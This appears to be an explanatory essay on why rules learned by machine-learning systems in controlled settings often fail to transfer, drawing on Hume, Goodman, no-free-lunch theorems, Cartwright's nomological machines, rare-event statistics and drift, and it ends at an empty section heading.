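# Why patterns learned in controlled environments do not transfer reliably to the real world

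## Induction, regularities and controlled environments

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns general patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers usually collect or simulate these examples under conditions they choose. The patterns often hold for new examples of the same kind, but some fail when people use the system in a hospital, on a road or in an unfamiliar kitchen. This problem is older than computers. Philosophers treat it as a weakness of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones or to a general rule.

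In the chapter *On Induction* of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Suppose the man brings food on 100 days and comes without it on day 101. From the second day on, the chicken expects food when it sees him, and it is right 99 times in a row. It observes and remembers everything correctly, but its inference from "food has come with this man every day so far" to "food will come with this man today" fails on day 101. By Russell's principle of induction, more cases without an exception make the next case more probable, so the chicken has better grounds for its expectation on day 101 than on any day before.

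The chicken had found a regularity, a pattern that holds across all the observed cases, whatever produces it. It did not know the mechanism, the arrangement of causes behind the pattern. Russell doesn't give the man's motives, but he was presumably raising the chicken to eat it. If so, a single plan produced both the feeding and its end, and each meal added to the evidence for the regularity while bringing the chicken closer to being killed.

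*On Induction* gives another example, which shows what a better rule might look like. The rule "unsupported bodies in air fall" is true of stones and cups but false of balloons and aeroplanes. The laws of motion and gravitation explain both the falling stone and the rising balloon. Someone who has only handled stones would see the same results whether they believed the crude rule or the laws. Any preference for one over the other must therefore come from something other than the stones, which machine-learning researchers call inductive bias.

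The chicken's inference was not stupid. Russell thought that an induction could be sound and still have a false conclusion, because a probability is always relative to some body of data. In his example, a man who has seen a great many white swans concludes that probably all swans are white. Black swans exist, but the man reasoned well from the data he had. If he also knew that colour varies a good deal within many species, he ought to be less confident. Knowing what happened to the previous year's chickens would likewise have given the chicken reason to be less confident.

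### Two inductive steps

True premises guarantee a true conclusion in a deduction but not in an induction. A deduction can move from particular facts to a general statement, and an induction can move from a general premise to a particular case, contrary to the common view that deduction runs from the general to the particular and induction from the particular to the general. *The Problem of Induction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) gives an example of each. It is a deduction to argue that New York and Delaware are east of the Mississippi, so everything that is either New York or Delaware is east of the Mississippi. It is an induction to argue that all observed emeralds have been green, so the next one will be green.

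New information can also undermine an induction, whereas a valid deduction stays valid however many premises are added. For example, a patient's symptoms may support a diagnosis of flu, but learning that the patient has been vaccinated against flu undermines that diagnosis, even though the symptoms have not changed. Similarly, an inference that is reasonable given the facts of one setting can become unreasonable when someone learns one more fact about another setting.

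Induction involves two steps that are easy to confuse. *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's later entry in the same encyclopedia, illustrates both with an example from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who first posed the problem. Bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far. One may infer that the next similar piece will nourish, or that bread of this sort nourishes in general. As Russell pointed out, the general rule is the riskier conclusion, because its truth would guarantee that the next piece nourishes, but the next piece may nourish even if the rule is false.

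A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. An urn holds three balls, each of them red or black, and nobody knows how many are red. Someone draws a ball, notes the colour and puts it back. Let the four possible contents (zero, one, two or three red balls) be equally likely at the start, and let the first draw be red. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives a probability of 1/6 to one red ball, 1/3 to two and 1/2 to three; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through this case. So the general rule "all the balls are red" stands at 50%. The chance that the next draw is red comes from adding up the possibilities:

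(1/6 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1) = 7/9, or about 78%.

By the same arithmetic, after two red draws in a row, the next draw has about an 86% probability of being red, and the general rule has a 64% probability of being true. After ten, the probabilities are 99.4% and 98.3%. Repetition brings both closer to certainty, as Russell's principle requires, and nearly closes the gap between them.

All of this assumes that every draw comes from the same urn. If somebody swaps the urn after the tenth draw, 99.4% is still correct for the old urn but has no bearing on the new one. Many failures of learned patterns happen in this way, except that the change is seldom so complete and people may not notice it.

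### How developers train and test a model

A developer wants a program that spots bruised apples. She has 10,000 photographs of apples, and a colleague has marked each one "bruised" or "sound". Her model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights, which determine its answer for a given photograph. In a neural network, the kind of model behind current general-purpose systems, the weights are the strengths of the connections between simple units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes training as repeated correction, in which the model produces an answer and, when the answer is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance. After training, the weights hold some pattern that separates bruised apples from sound ones.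 Nobody wrote the pattern down, and the developer may have no easy way to find out what it is.

Before training, she sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs. A high score on the other 8,000 would prove little, since a model with enough weights could store all 8,000 answers. She then runs the trained model on the 2,000, and if it gets 1,900 right she reports an accuracy of 95%. This is called a held-out test, and it is useful because it detects a model that has only memorised its examples. But the 2,000 photographs come from the same orchard and the same camera as the rest, and the same colleague judged which apples were bruised. The 95% is therefore strong evidence that the model will probably classify the next photograph from that source correctly, but much weaker evidence that it has learned a general rule about bruised apples.

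A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets developers compare their models. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, leading models scored over 90% on a benchmark of undergraduate-level exams and over 80% on one of graduate-level science questions. A benchmark is a held-out test only if its questions are not in the training data. Many models may have trained on benchmark questions, and most developers neither track nor disclose this.

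The models that took those examinations are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and perform tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns from billions or trillions of varied examples of text over weeks or months, typically by predicting the next fragment of a passage. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen body of data, such as medical documents, to improve it in one field or change how it answers.

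Reinforcement learning, by contrast, does not require the developer to supply correct answers for the model to copy. The model produces outputs and receives a reward for desirable ones and a penalty for undesirable ones. The reward sometimes reflects human raters' preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs properly.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, memory or computer control, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Deployment is the use of a system for its real purpose, outside training and testing, by the public or the developer's own staff.

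Each stage of training relies on a different inductive step. Pre-training generalizes from text that people have already written to text they have yet to write, which is a fairly small step for most purposes. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks generalizes from tasks that somebody could score to tasks that nobody scored, and there is less evidence that this step is reliable. Bengio and colleagues found experts divided on whether the large gains in mathematics and programming would carry over to other fields, since most of the research had been limited to those two.

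### What a controlled environment holds fixed

A controlled environment is a setting in which someone has fixed which factors vary, how they vary and what counts as success. The collection of apple photographs is one example, because its proportion of bruised fruit and range of lighting are fixed. Only two answers are allowed, and the colleague's label is correct by definition. The collection cannot include a pear or an apple that two inspectors would disagree about.

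The rules of a board game such as Go make it a controlled environment. They determine which moves are legal and how the final position decides the winner, and both players can see the whole board. Opponents' choices vary a great deal, but no opponent can change the legal moves or the winning condition during a game. A program can therefore play against itself as many times as its computing resources allow, and every game it plays is a real game of Go.

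A simulator is somewhere between these and the physical world. It is a program that computes, for example, how a virtual robot arm moves and what its camera would register. The programmers choose the friction of the table, the weight of the cups and the events that earn a reward, and they can vary all of these as widely as they like. But they cannot include a factor that did not occur to them, so the simulator will have no wet tables if nobody thought of them.

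An open setting, such as a kitchen or a stock market, is one in which new factors can enter, frequencies can change and people can react to the system. Openness is a matter of degree, and this first description does not specify the exact conditions that make a setting closed. The chicken's yard is hard to classify. For 100 days it appeared to be a controlled environment, because one man decided what came and when, but he was free to change it.

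### The question

AI systems often perform impressively in tests before deployment and less well in real conditions, a difference that Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap". They report that AI systems diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians did in certain simulated settings, but still lacked the reliability that a clinic requires. They also cite a finding that a pop-up advertisement could derail a web agent's entire task. Their evidence predates December 2025 and the systems have improved since, so these cases are better taken as illustrations of the gap than as a measure of its present size.

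But learned patterns often do transfer. The same review describes robots that could follow an instruction like "clean the kitchen" in controlled rooms that were new to them, but they coped badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events. The contrast was even sharper in a study of everyday cultural knowledge that the review cites, in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopia.

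Two obvious explanations are therefore inadequate, because they show at most that a learned rule can fail, not when it will. The first is that induction never guarantees its conclusions. This applies equally to tomorrow's sunrise and the chicken's breakfast, so it doesn't explain why the robot copes with an unfamiliar room but fumbles an unfamiliar object. The second is that the real world is messy, but it was equally messy in the cases where transfer succeeded.

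John Stuart Mill posed the general problem in 1843 when he asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general conclusion, while in other cases a vast number of instances without one known exception hardly help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the passengers on a bus. If one seated passenger is moving north, they all are, because the bus carries them together. But if the first forty turn out to have birthdays on prime-numbered days of the month, the forty-first may still have been born on the 8th, because nothing comparable connects their birthdays.

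A machine learning system has learned a rule in one setting, and the rule has passed a held-out test there. What has to stay the same for the rule to work in another setting, and how could anyone find out beforehand? A good answer has to explain why some rules transfer as well as why others fail. It should also be usable before deployment, when the developer has only her original sample, like the forty passengers, and needs to know whether the rule resembles their direction of travel or their birthdays.

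## Why observed instances do not fix the general rule

Hume argued that observations alone can never establish which general rule is correct. On his view, the developer with 10,000 apple photographs could not settle which rule about bruises is correct just by collecting more. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved a version of his claim with a short counting argument.

### Hume's argument

Hume's argument has four premises:

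1. Every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that nature is uniform, so that the unobserved cases will resemble the observed ones.
2. Anyone who wants to justify this assumption must either deduce it without appeal to experience or argue for it from experience.
3. Nobody can deduce it, because there is no contradiction in a world where bread stops nourishing people tomorrow.
4. Nobody can argue for it from experience without going in a circle. "Nature has been uniform so far, so it will stay uniform" is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, so by premise 1 it assumes what it is supposed to prove.

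If all four premises are true, nobody can justify the assumption or any inference that depends on it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the third premise implies that inductions could usually fail, not just sometimes, without contradiction. So weakening "this bread will nourish me" to "this bread will probably nourish me" doesn't help.

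The first premise is the easiest to attack. In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume made a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of every child. On this view, the inference about bread depends on facts about wheat and digestion, and the inference about bus passengers depends on facts about buses. John Norton's "material theory" of induction is similar.

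These local assumptions also need support, which comes from further inductions with assumptions of their own. Hume's circle therefore becomes an endless regress, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim that the local view defeats his argument. But the local view does leave the developer better off, because she can find out whether two orchards grow the same variety of apple, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether nature as a whole is uniform.

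### Goodman's riddle

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed that even if the future were guaranteed to resemble the past, people still wouldn't know what to predict, because many different futures would each continue some pattern from the past.

Goodman's example uses an invented word, "grue". Choose a date, say 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green, so every one of them has also been grue. The same stones therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules disagree about an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2031, which should be green by the first rule and blue by the second. (No stone has to change colour for the second rule to be true.)

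"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but that impression depends on the vocabulary one starts with, not on the emeralds. Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which would mean grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

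The developer's photographs also fit more than one rule. Both "dark patches mean bruises" and "dark patches mean bruises in this orchard, and pale patches mean bruises everywhere else" are consistent with all of them.

### Counting the rules that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a short proof of this. A problem with n possible inputs and k possible outputs has k^n possible rules, because a rule assigns one of the k outputs to each input. If a learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs, each of the remaining n − m inputs could still have any of the k outputs, so k^(n−m) rules fit the data.

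Choosing an output for an input the learner has not seen fills one more row and leaves n − m − 1 open, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting rules give that output. This number is the same for every output, so 1/k of the fitting rules give each possible output. More observations greatly reduce the number of fitting rules, but the remaining rules still split evenly at every unseen input.

One example uses arithmetic modulo 19, where the only numbers are 0 to 18 and counting past 18 starts again at 0. A learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must then predict f(0).

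Almost everyone would guess the rule f(x) = x, which predicts 0. But consider this rule:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At 4, 8 and 11, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term is too, and the output equals the input, as observed. At 0, the extra term is (−4) × (−8) × (−11) = −352. Adding 19 nineteen times, which changes nothing on this clock, brings it to 9. So a cubic rule that fits all the data gives 9 for an input of 0.

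Doubling the extra term gives a rule that predicts 18, and tripling it gives one that predicts 8. Multiplying the term by each whole number from 0 to 18 produces each of the 19 possible predictions at 0 exactly once. In all, 19^16 rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible value at 0.

There is a statistical reason to prefer rules from a small family, since a good fit is then less likely to be luck, but this does not identify which small family contains the truth. The rule f(x) = x is one of only 361 straight-line rules on this clock (19 slopes times 19 starting values), compared with 130,321 rules in the family that also allows squares and cubes. But the cubic above also belongs to a family of 361, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That family looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues built it to contain the cubic,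 yet a learner who had happened to start with it would have the same protection against a lucky fit as one who started with straight lines.

A held-out test doesn't distinguish these two rules either. If the learner had trained on 4 and 8 and held out 11 for testing, both rules would have passed.

### What "no free lunch" means

Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems, because a learner's success on some problems is offset by failure on others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which someone guesses on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. A method that predicts more of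 the same therefore has the same overall record as one that always predicts a change.

David Wolpert, who proved the best-known of these theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. That average rests on the very strong assumption that every history is equally likely. If this were true, past observations would carry no information about future ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls the assumption absurd for real situations, noting that people who have seen only black ravens do not think the next one is just as likely to be white.

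Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the average. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This rules out a universal learner, but some learners could still be much better than others in the actual world.

### Why experience of earlier problems is not enough

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same proof applies when people defend a preference by its record, for example by saying that it is sensible to try straight lines first because they have worked before. If the problems are numbered in order and the complete solution of each is treated as a single output, learning which kinds of solution to expect means filling in a larger table with one row for each problem. The tables that fit the problems already solved again split evenly over the next row, which is Hume's fourth premise in mathematical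 form. Even if a learner had met a thousand problems on the 19-hour clock and the answer was f(x) = x every time, the histories consistent with that experience would divide equally among all 19^19 possible answers to the next problem.

Evolution does not by itself solve this problem, even though animals are born with useful expectations that they did not learn. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population in which each creature's genes compute some rule on the clock. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that give the correct output survive. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor answers those three correctly. If the original population contained all the rules in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will answer a new input correctly on the fourth day. Selection has preserved correct answers to past inputs without improving the answers to new ones.

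Real populations presumably did not begin so evenly mixed. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that simple rules were common from the start because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more often than complicated ones. Experience can greatly strengthen a preference like this once it exists, but it could not have created the first one.

### Three defences of a preference

An inductive bias is what makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same data equally well. The word doesn't imply prejudice or error, since a learner with no bias could only guess. Some biases exclude rules, as when a developer allows only straight lines. Others only penalize certain rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, fitted curves with a program that could use high powers of x but penalized higher powers more heavily. It did at least about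 as well as a simple curve when data were scarce and a complicated one when data were plentiful.

If every learner needs a bias, what could justify a particular one? Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the user has to supply it. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules, and their job is to do well relative to that set. The simplest picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose there are F candidates and s examples, drawn independently from one distribution (the probabilities with which different cases occur in a setting). Then the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

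√(ln F / 2s).

With a million candidates and the developer's 8,000 training photographs, the excess is at most about three percentage points. An algorithm that picked the candidate with the most mistakes would choose one close to the worst, which is a good reason to prefer the first algorithm whatever the candidates are.

This guarantee has two limits. If the best of the million rules misclassifies half the apples, the chosen rule will do no better. The guarantee also requires new photographs to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it doesn't cover another orchard. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of candidate rules needs its own justification, and that the search for one leads back to Hume's problem of induction.

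Goldblum and colleagues use evidence to defend a specific bias, a preference for simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that produces the data. A very short program can produce a million zeros in a row, but fewer than one in 500,000 sequences can be shortened by even 20 binary digits. Goldblum and colleagues found that trained networks could greatly compress the labels of most of the data sets they tried, which would be almost impossible if real data were typical of all possible data.

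They also found that networks are biased towards simple outputs before any training. With random weights, GPT-2, an early language model, produced simple ten-symbol sequences far more often than complex ones. In another experiment, they rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, into meaningless pictures, and networks designed for images learned to make predictions from them.

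These results are strong evidence against the claim that the no-free-lunch theorems prove general-purpose learning cannot work, but they are less useful on the question of transfer. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a learner that is unsuited to a whole problem from a trained model that fails on cases outside its training distribution. A preference for simplicity may prevent the first failure and still allow the second, as the chicken's very simple rule shows. Ebtekar and colleagues add that past success cannot justify this preference at the most basic level, for the reason illustrated by the numbered problems.

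Ebtekar and colleagues start instead from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate predictor. Each program's starting weight halves with every additional bit of its length. The method takes the weighted average of all the programs' predictions, and after each observation it increases the weights of the programs that predicted well.

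The method's mathematical appeal is a simple bound on its loss. A predictor's loss depends on the probability it gave to what happened, with a probability of 1/2 adding one bit, 1/4 adding two, and so on. A program that is 100 bits long starts with a weight of 1/2^100, so the average gives the observed sequence at least 1/2^100 of the probability that the program gave it. The method's total loss therefore exceeds the program's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence becomes.

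No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence it will never learn by always choosing a next symbol to which it gave a probability of 50% or less. The sequence follows a definite rule, so another program could predict it perfectly. Every predictor that a computer can run therefore misses some pattern that a different one would find.

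Ebtekar and colleagues treat the method as an ideal, but they measure a program's length given all the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy on the shelf needs only the words "text of *Hamlet*" to locate it. They prove that a rival can do much better than this ideal predictor only if the rival's code contains information about the data that was not otherwise available. On the 19-hour clock, someone could easily write a program that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4, but nobody could single out the cubic that early, because its formula has all three observations built into it.

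This explains rather well why f(x) = x is the sensible guess. But the claim is only that the ideal predictor does as well as possible with the available information, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that this predictor may still be wrong.

### Simplicity depends on the language

The weakness of preferring short descriptions is that length depends on the language. In ordinary algebra, f(x) = x is shorter than the cubic. In a language with a built-in symbol g for the cubic, the cubic is just g(x), while the rule that returns its input unchanged becomes g(x) − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). The change of language reverses which rule is shorter, as it does with "green" and "grue". Any set of preferences can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the favoured outcomes.

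The usual answer is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, and that length eventually becomes small compared with the data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of the underlying machine, which determines the language.

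But it may take a very large amount of data to outweigh the choice of machine. Sterkenburg notes that, for any particular sequence, there is no limit to how far two choices of machine can differ. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any way of behaving, in any environment, can count as optimal on some machine. A developer with 8,000 photographs cannot assume that she has enough data.

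Ebtekar and colleagues reply that nobody chooses a language without prior information. The languages people already use are part of that information, and none has a special symbol for the cubic. This reasonably explains why people agree on what is simple, but it does not guarantee that the rules they find simple are the ones that hold in the world. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity is important to Solomonoff's method, since its long-run success comes from giving every candidate some weight, and many other weightings would work as well.

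### What the proof leaves open

The counting proof shows that data from one setting can never show on their own that a rule will work in another; some assumption about the world has to connect the two. But the proof gives no reason to think that any particular assumption is false. Someone may have made the table on the 19-hour clock by copying each input into the output column. Then f(x) = x is correct for all 16 inputs that the learner has not seen, even though quintillions of other rules also fit the data. The number of other rules would be evidence against f(x) = x only if all the rules were equally likely. That is also an assumption about the world, and nobody could learn anything if it were true.

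To know whether a rule learned in one orchard will transfer to the next, a developer has to find out whether anything connects the two orchards.

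## How controlled and open settings differ

Chemists measure a few samples of the metal bismuth, find that each melts at 271°C and conclude that all bismuth does. If they reasoned the same way from a few samples of wax that melted at 91°C, they would be wrong. Both arguments have the form "some A's are B, so all A's are B", so the form can't explain why only one of them is good. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, looks for the explanation in facts about bismuth and wax.

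### Facts that support an inference

Samples of an element generally share their physical properties, so samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature even if they differ in shape or location. There are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points. Waxes are various mixtures of hydrocarbons and need not all melt at the same temperature. Norton holds that every good induction rests on some fact about its own subject, like the one about elements, whether or not the person drawing the conclusion knows it. He concludes that "all induction is local" because these facts hold only in particular domains.

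Norton argues that requiring the A's to belong to a uniform group does not save the general form, because nobody can define "uniform" without mentioning particular facts, except as "the sort of group for which this inference works", which is circular.

His account suggests that the apple developer can use knowledge of how bruises form, as well as take more photographs. Apple flesh turns brown when damaged cells release an enzyme that speeds up a reaction with oxygen. This happens in nearly all varieties, so she has some reason to expect dark patches to indicate bruises in the next orchard too. But if that orchard's apples have dark red skin, it may hide the browning from her camera.

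### What an experiment shuts out

The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar, the founder of critical realism, thought other philosophers had overlooked what is special about experiments. He told Buch-Hansen (2005), in *Critical realism in the social sciences*, that an experimenter tries to access one mechanism by excluding all the others. Bhaskar called the result a closed system, in which one kind of event regularly follows another, a pattern called a constant conjunction. For example, a feather and a coin fall side by side in a tube with no air. Outdoors, the wind may carry the feather away, although gravity pulls on it just the same.

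*Reconstructing Bhaskar's Transcendental Analysis of Experimental Activity* (McWherter, 2012) sets out Bhaskar's argument. Scientists build the experimental setting and start the sequence of events themselves. Inside that setting, event B reliably follows event A. If B followed A just as reliably everywhere else, scientists could watch it happen and wouldn't need the experiment. They do need it, so the world outside must be, to a significant extent, an open system in which such constant sequences are missing. Yet scientists apply the laws they find in experiments to the world outside, so a law can't be the same thing as a constant sequence. Bhaskar concluded that a law describes the tendency of a mechanism, which continues to operate even when other mechanisms mask its effect.

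The political theorist Alex Callinicos objected that the argument begins with an interpretation of what scientists do, which others are free to reject. A simpler objection is that experiments can be worthwhile even where regularities are plentiful, because they help to separate causes from things that merely accompany them. If a cock crowed before sunrise every morning, that would be a constant sequence outside any laboratory, but an experimenter would still learn something by keeping the cock quiet for a day. The argument does draw attention to the fact that experimenters often have to work hard to produce a stable sequence, and that a rule learned from that sequence may depend on their work, but it does not establish how open the world is.

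### The arrangement behind a regularity

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argues that a regularity occurs only where there is a "nomological machine", or law-generating machine. *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them* (Pemberton and Cartwright, 2014) defines this as a sufficiently stable arrangement whose parts, acting together repeatedly, produce a regularity. (*Ceteris paribus* means "other things being equal".) For example, "Press the lever and toast pops up" is a reliable rule about a working toaster, but it fails if the toaster is broken and doesn't apply to the lever on a toilet cistern. The toaster's designer made the rule reliable by choosing dependable parts, fastening them together and shielding them from disturbance.

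The relevant machine is harder to see in social policy. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave mothers financial assistance and taught them about child nutrition, and malnutrition among their children fell markedly. The same measures failed in Bangladesh, where the machine in this case, the family, had different parts. Pemberton and Cartwright explain that mothers-in-law there controlled the family's money and food buying, while men did the shopping, so teaching the mothers had little effect on what the children ate.

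A randomized trial, which assigns people to a treatment by chance and compares them with an untreated group, can show that a nutrition programme worked in Tamil Nadu. Its great advantage is that researchers don't need to know what else affects nutrition, because chance balances the other causes between the groups. But they can therefore finish a successful trial without learning what else the programme depended on, such as who buys the food. Pemberton and Cartwright conclude that such trials are most useful to people who already know a fair amount about how these causes work together to produce the result.

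A regularity can also fail because people apply it on a larger scale. Cartwright's *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’* discusses trials in Tennessee in which smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut its class sizes almost in half statewide within about a year, and scores hardly improved. The widely accepted explanation is that the state suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, and the quality of both fell. Smaller classes may still have helped, since scores might have been even worse with poorer teaching in large classes. Cartwright would say that small classes kept their tendency to raise scores, just as the earth still pulls on a pin that a magnet lifts, but an official who had forecast higher scores would still have been wrong.

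### What control supplies

Norton's facts, Bhaskar's closed systems and Cartwright's machines overlap a good deal. Together they suggest four things that a controlled environment provides and an open setting may lack. The apple photographs illustrate all four.

1. A fixed set of factors. The collection contains only apples from one orchard, photographed with one camera. A packing shed may also receive pears, leaves and apples with a new kind of polish.
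2. Fixed frequencies. If one apple in ten is bruised in the training photographs, one in ten is bruised in the held-out photographs too, give or take some luck. A hailstorm could raise the proportion to one in two.
3. No outside interference. Nobody knocks the camera while the colleague is taking pictures. In the shed, dust settles on the lens and a forklift truck blocks the light.
4. No reaction to the prediction. A photograph doesn't change when a model labels it. A grower whose pay depends on the label may learn to place apples with the bruised side down.

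If bruised apples become rarer, a model's warnings can become less reliable even if it judges each kind of apple as well as before. Suppose it flags 90% of bruised apples and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 apples are bruised, it flags 90 bruised apples and nine sound ones, so 91% of its warnings are correct. If only ten are bruised, it flags nine bruised apples and about ten sound ones, so more than half of its warnings are false.

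Some of the conditions are also easier for a developer to check than others. She can count the bruised apples in a new shed within a day, for example. Although she can't list the factors nobody has thought of, she can estimate how often her system will encounter something new.

### Rare cases

A perfect record is compatible with a surprisingly high rate of failure. Suppose a system completes n trials without failing, and each trial has the same unknown chance p of failure, independent of the others. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

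(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Russell's chicken, after 100 days with food, could have calculated that its chance of going without on any given day was at most about 3%. Its arithmetic would have been right, but the assumption that every day carried the same risk was false.

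*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a 2016 calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. If driverless cars travel n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on their fatality rate is about 3/n, which equals the human rate when n is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, according to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

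In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that self-driving cars would generally have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes many more miles than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

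Driverless fleets have since driven many more miles. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence that a learned driving system can work on public roads, although the company was assessing its own cars in cities it had chosen. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at RAND's rate human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so zero deaths would not be surprising even for them. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to detect a difference.

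All these calculations treat every mile as equally relevant to the next one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked RAND's problem defended this assumption as a best case, because evidence that is too thin even with "invariance of everything" is certainly too thin on real roads. But the post also criticizes RAND's starting point, because nobody builds a car without taking many precautions first. It is more realistic to ask how much a given number of miles adds to the confidence that engineers already had. This is close to Norton's advice, since facts about the brakes and sensors can support a conclusion that the mileage alone could not.

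The rule of three applies to a failure that the developer knows how to recognize. A different calculation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before. If a developer sorts 10,000 events from a car's log into kinds, such as "cyclist turns left", and 300 kinds occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind is 300/10,000, or 3%.

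An event picked at random from the log has a 3% chance of being the only one of its kind, which would make it new to anyone who had seen only the other 9,999. The next event after the log ends has nearly the same chance of being new. If the car meets 1,000 more events, about 30 of them should be of kinds that are not in the log.

This estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts events. She will probably find fewer one-off events if she counts all animals on the road as one kind than if she separates deer from dogs. A new kind of event isn't necessarily dangerous, because a car that brakes for any large object in its path will brake for a sofa even if it has never seen one on the road. The log also has to come from the same distribution as the driving that follows, so a log from Phoenix in summer can't provide an estimate for Oslo in January.

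### Drift

Conditions can also change gradually while a system is in use, which engineers call drift. Suppose the developer's orchard replaces a tenth of its original trees every year with a variety whose sound apples have dark speckles. Her model judges 95% of the original variety's apples correctly but only 50% of the new variety's. Its overall accuracy then falls by 4.5 percentage points a year, too gradually for anyone to notice a break on a particular day. It is 90.5% after one year and 72.5% after five.

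A bigger held-out test at the start would not have helped, because the new trees weren't there to photograph. Cartwright makes the same point about trials. Even if researchers enrolled the whole population they cared about, they would still be using the results to predict its future, and its make-up may change.

Drift also reduces the value of old evidence. A developer with 100,000 trials and no failures can claim an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate, but if only the last 1,000 trials resemble current conditions, the bound rises to 0.3%. She would need to keep collecting and labelling new cases to know which figure applies. Pemberton and Cartwright advise forecasters to watch whether the machine behind their model is still stable, and to look for a new technology or a change in tastes when the model starts to fail.

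### Forecasts that change what they forecast

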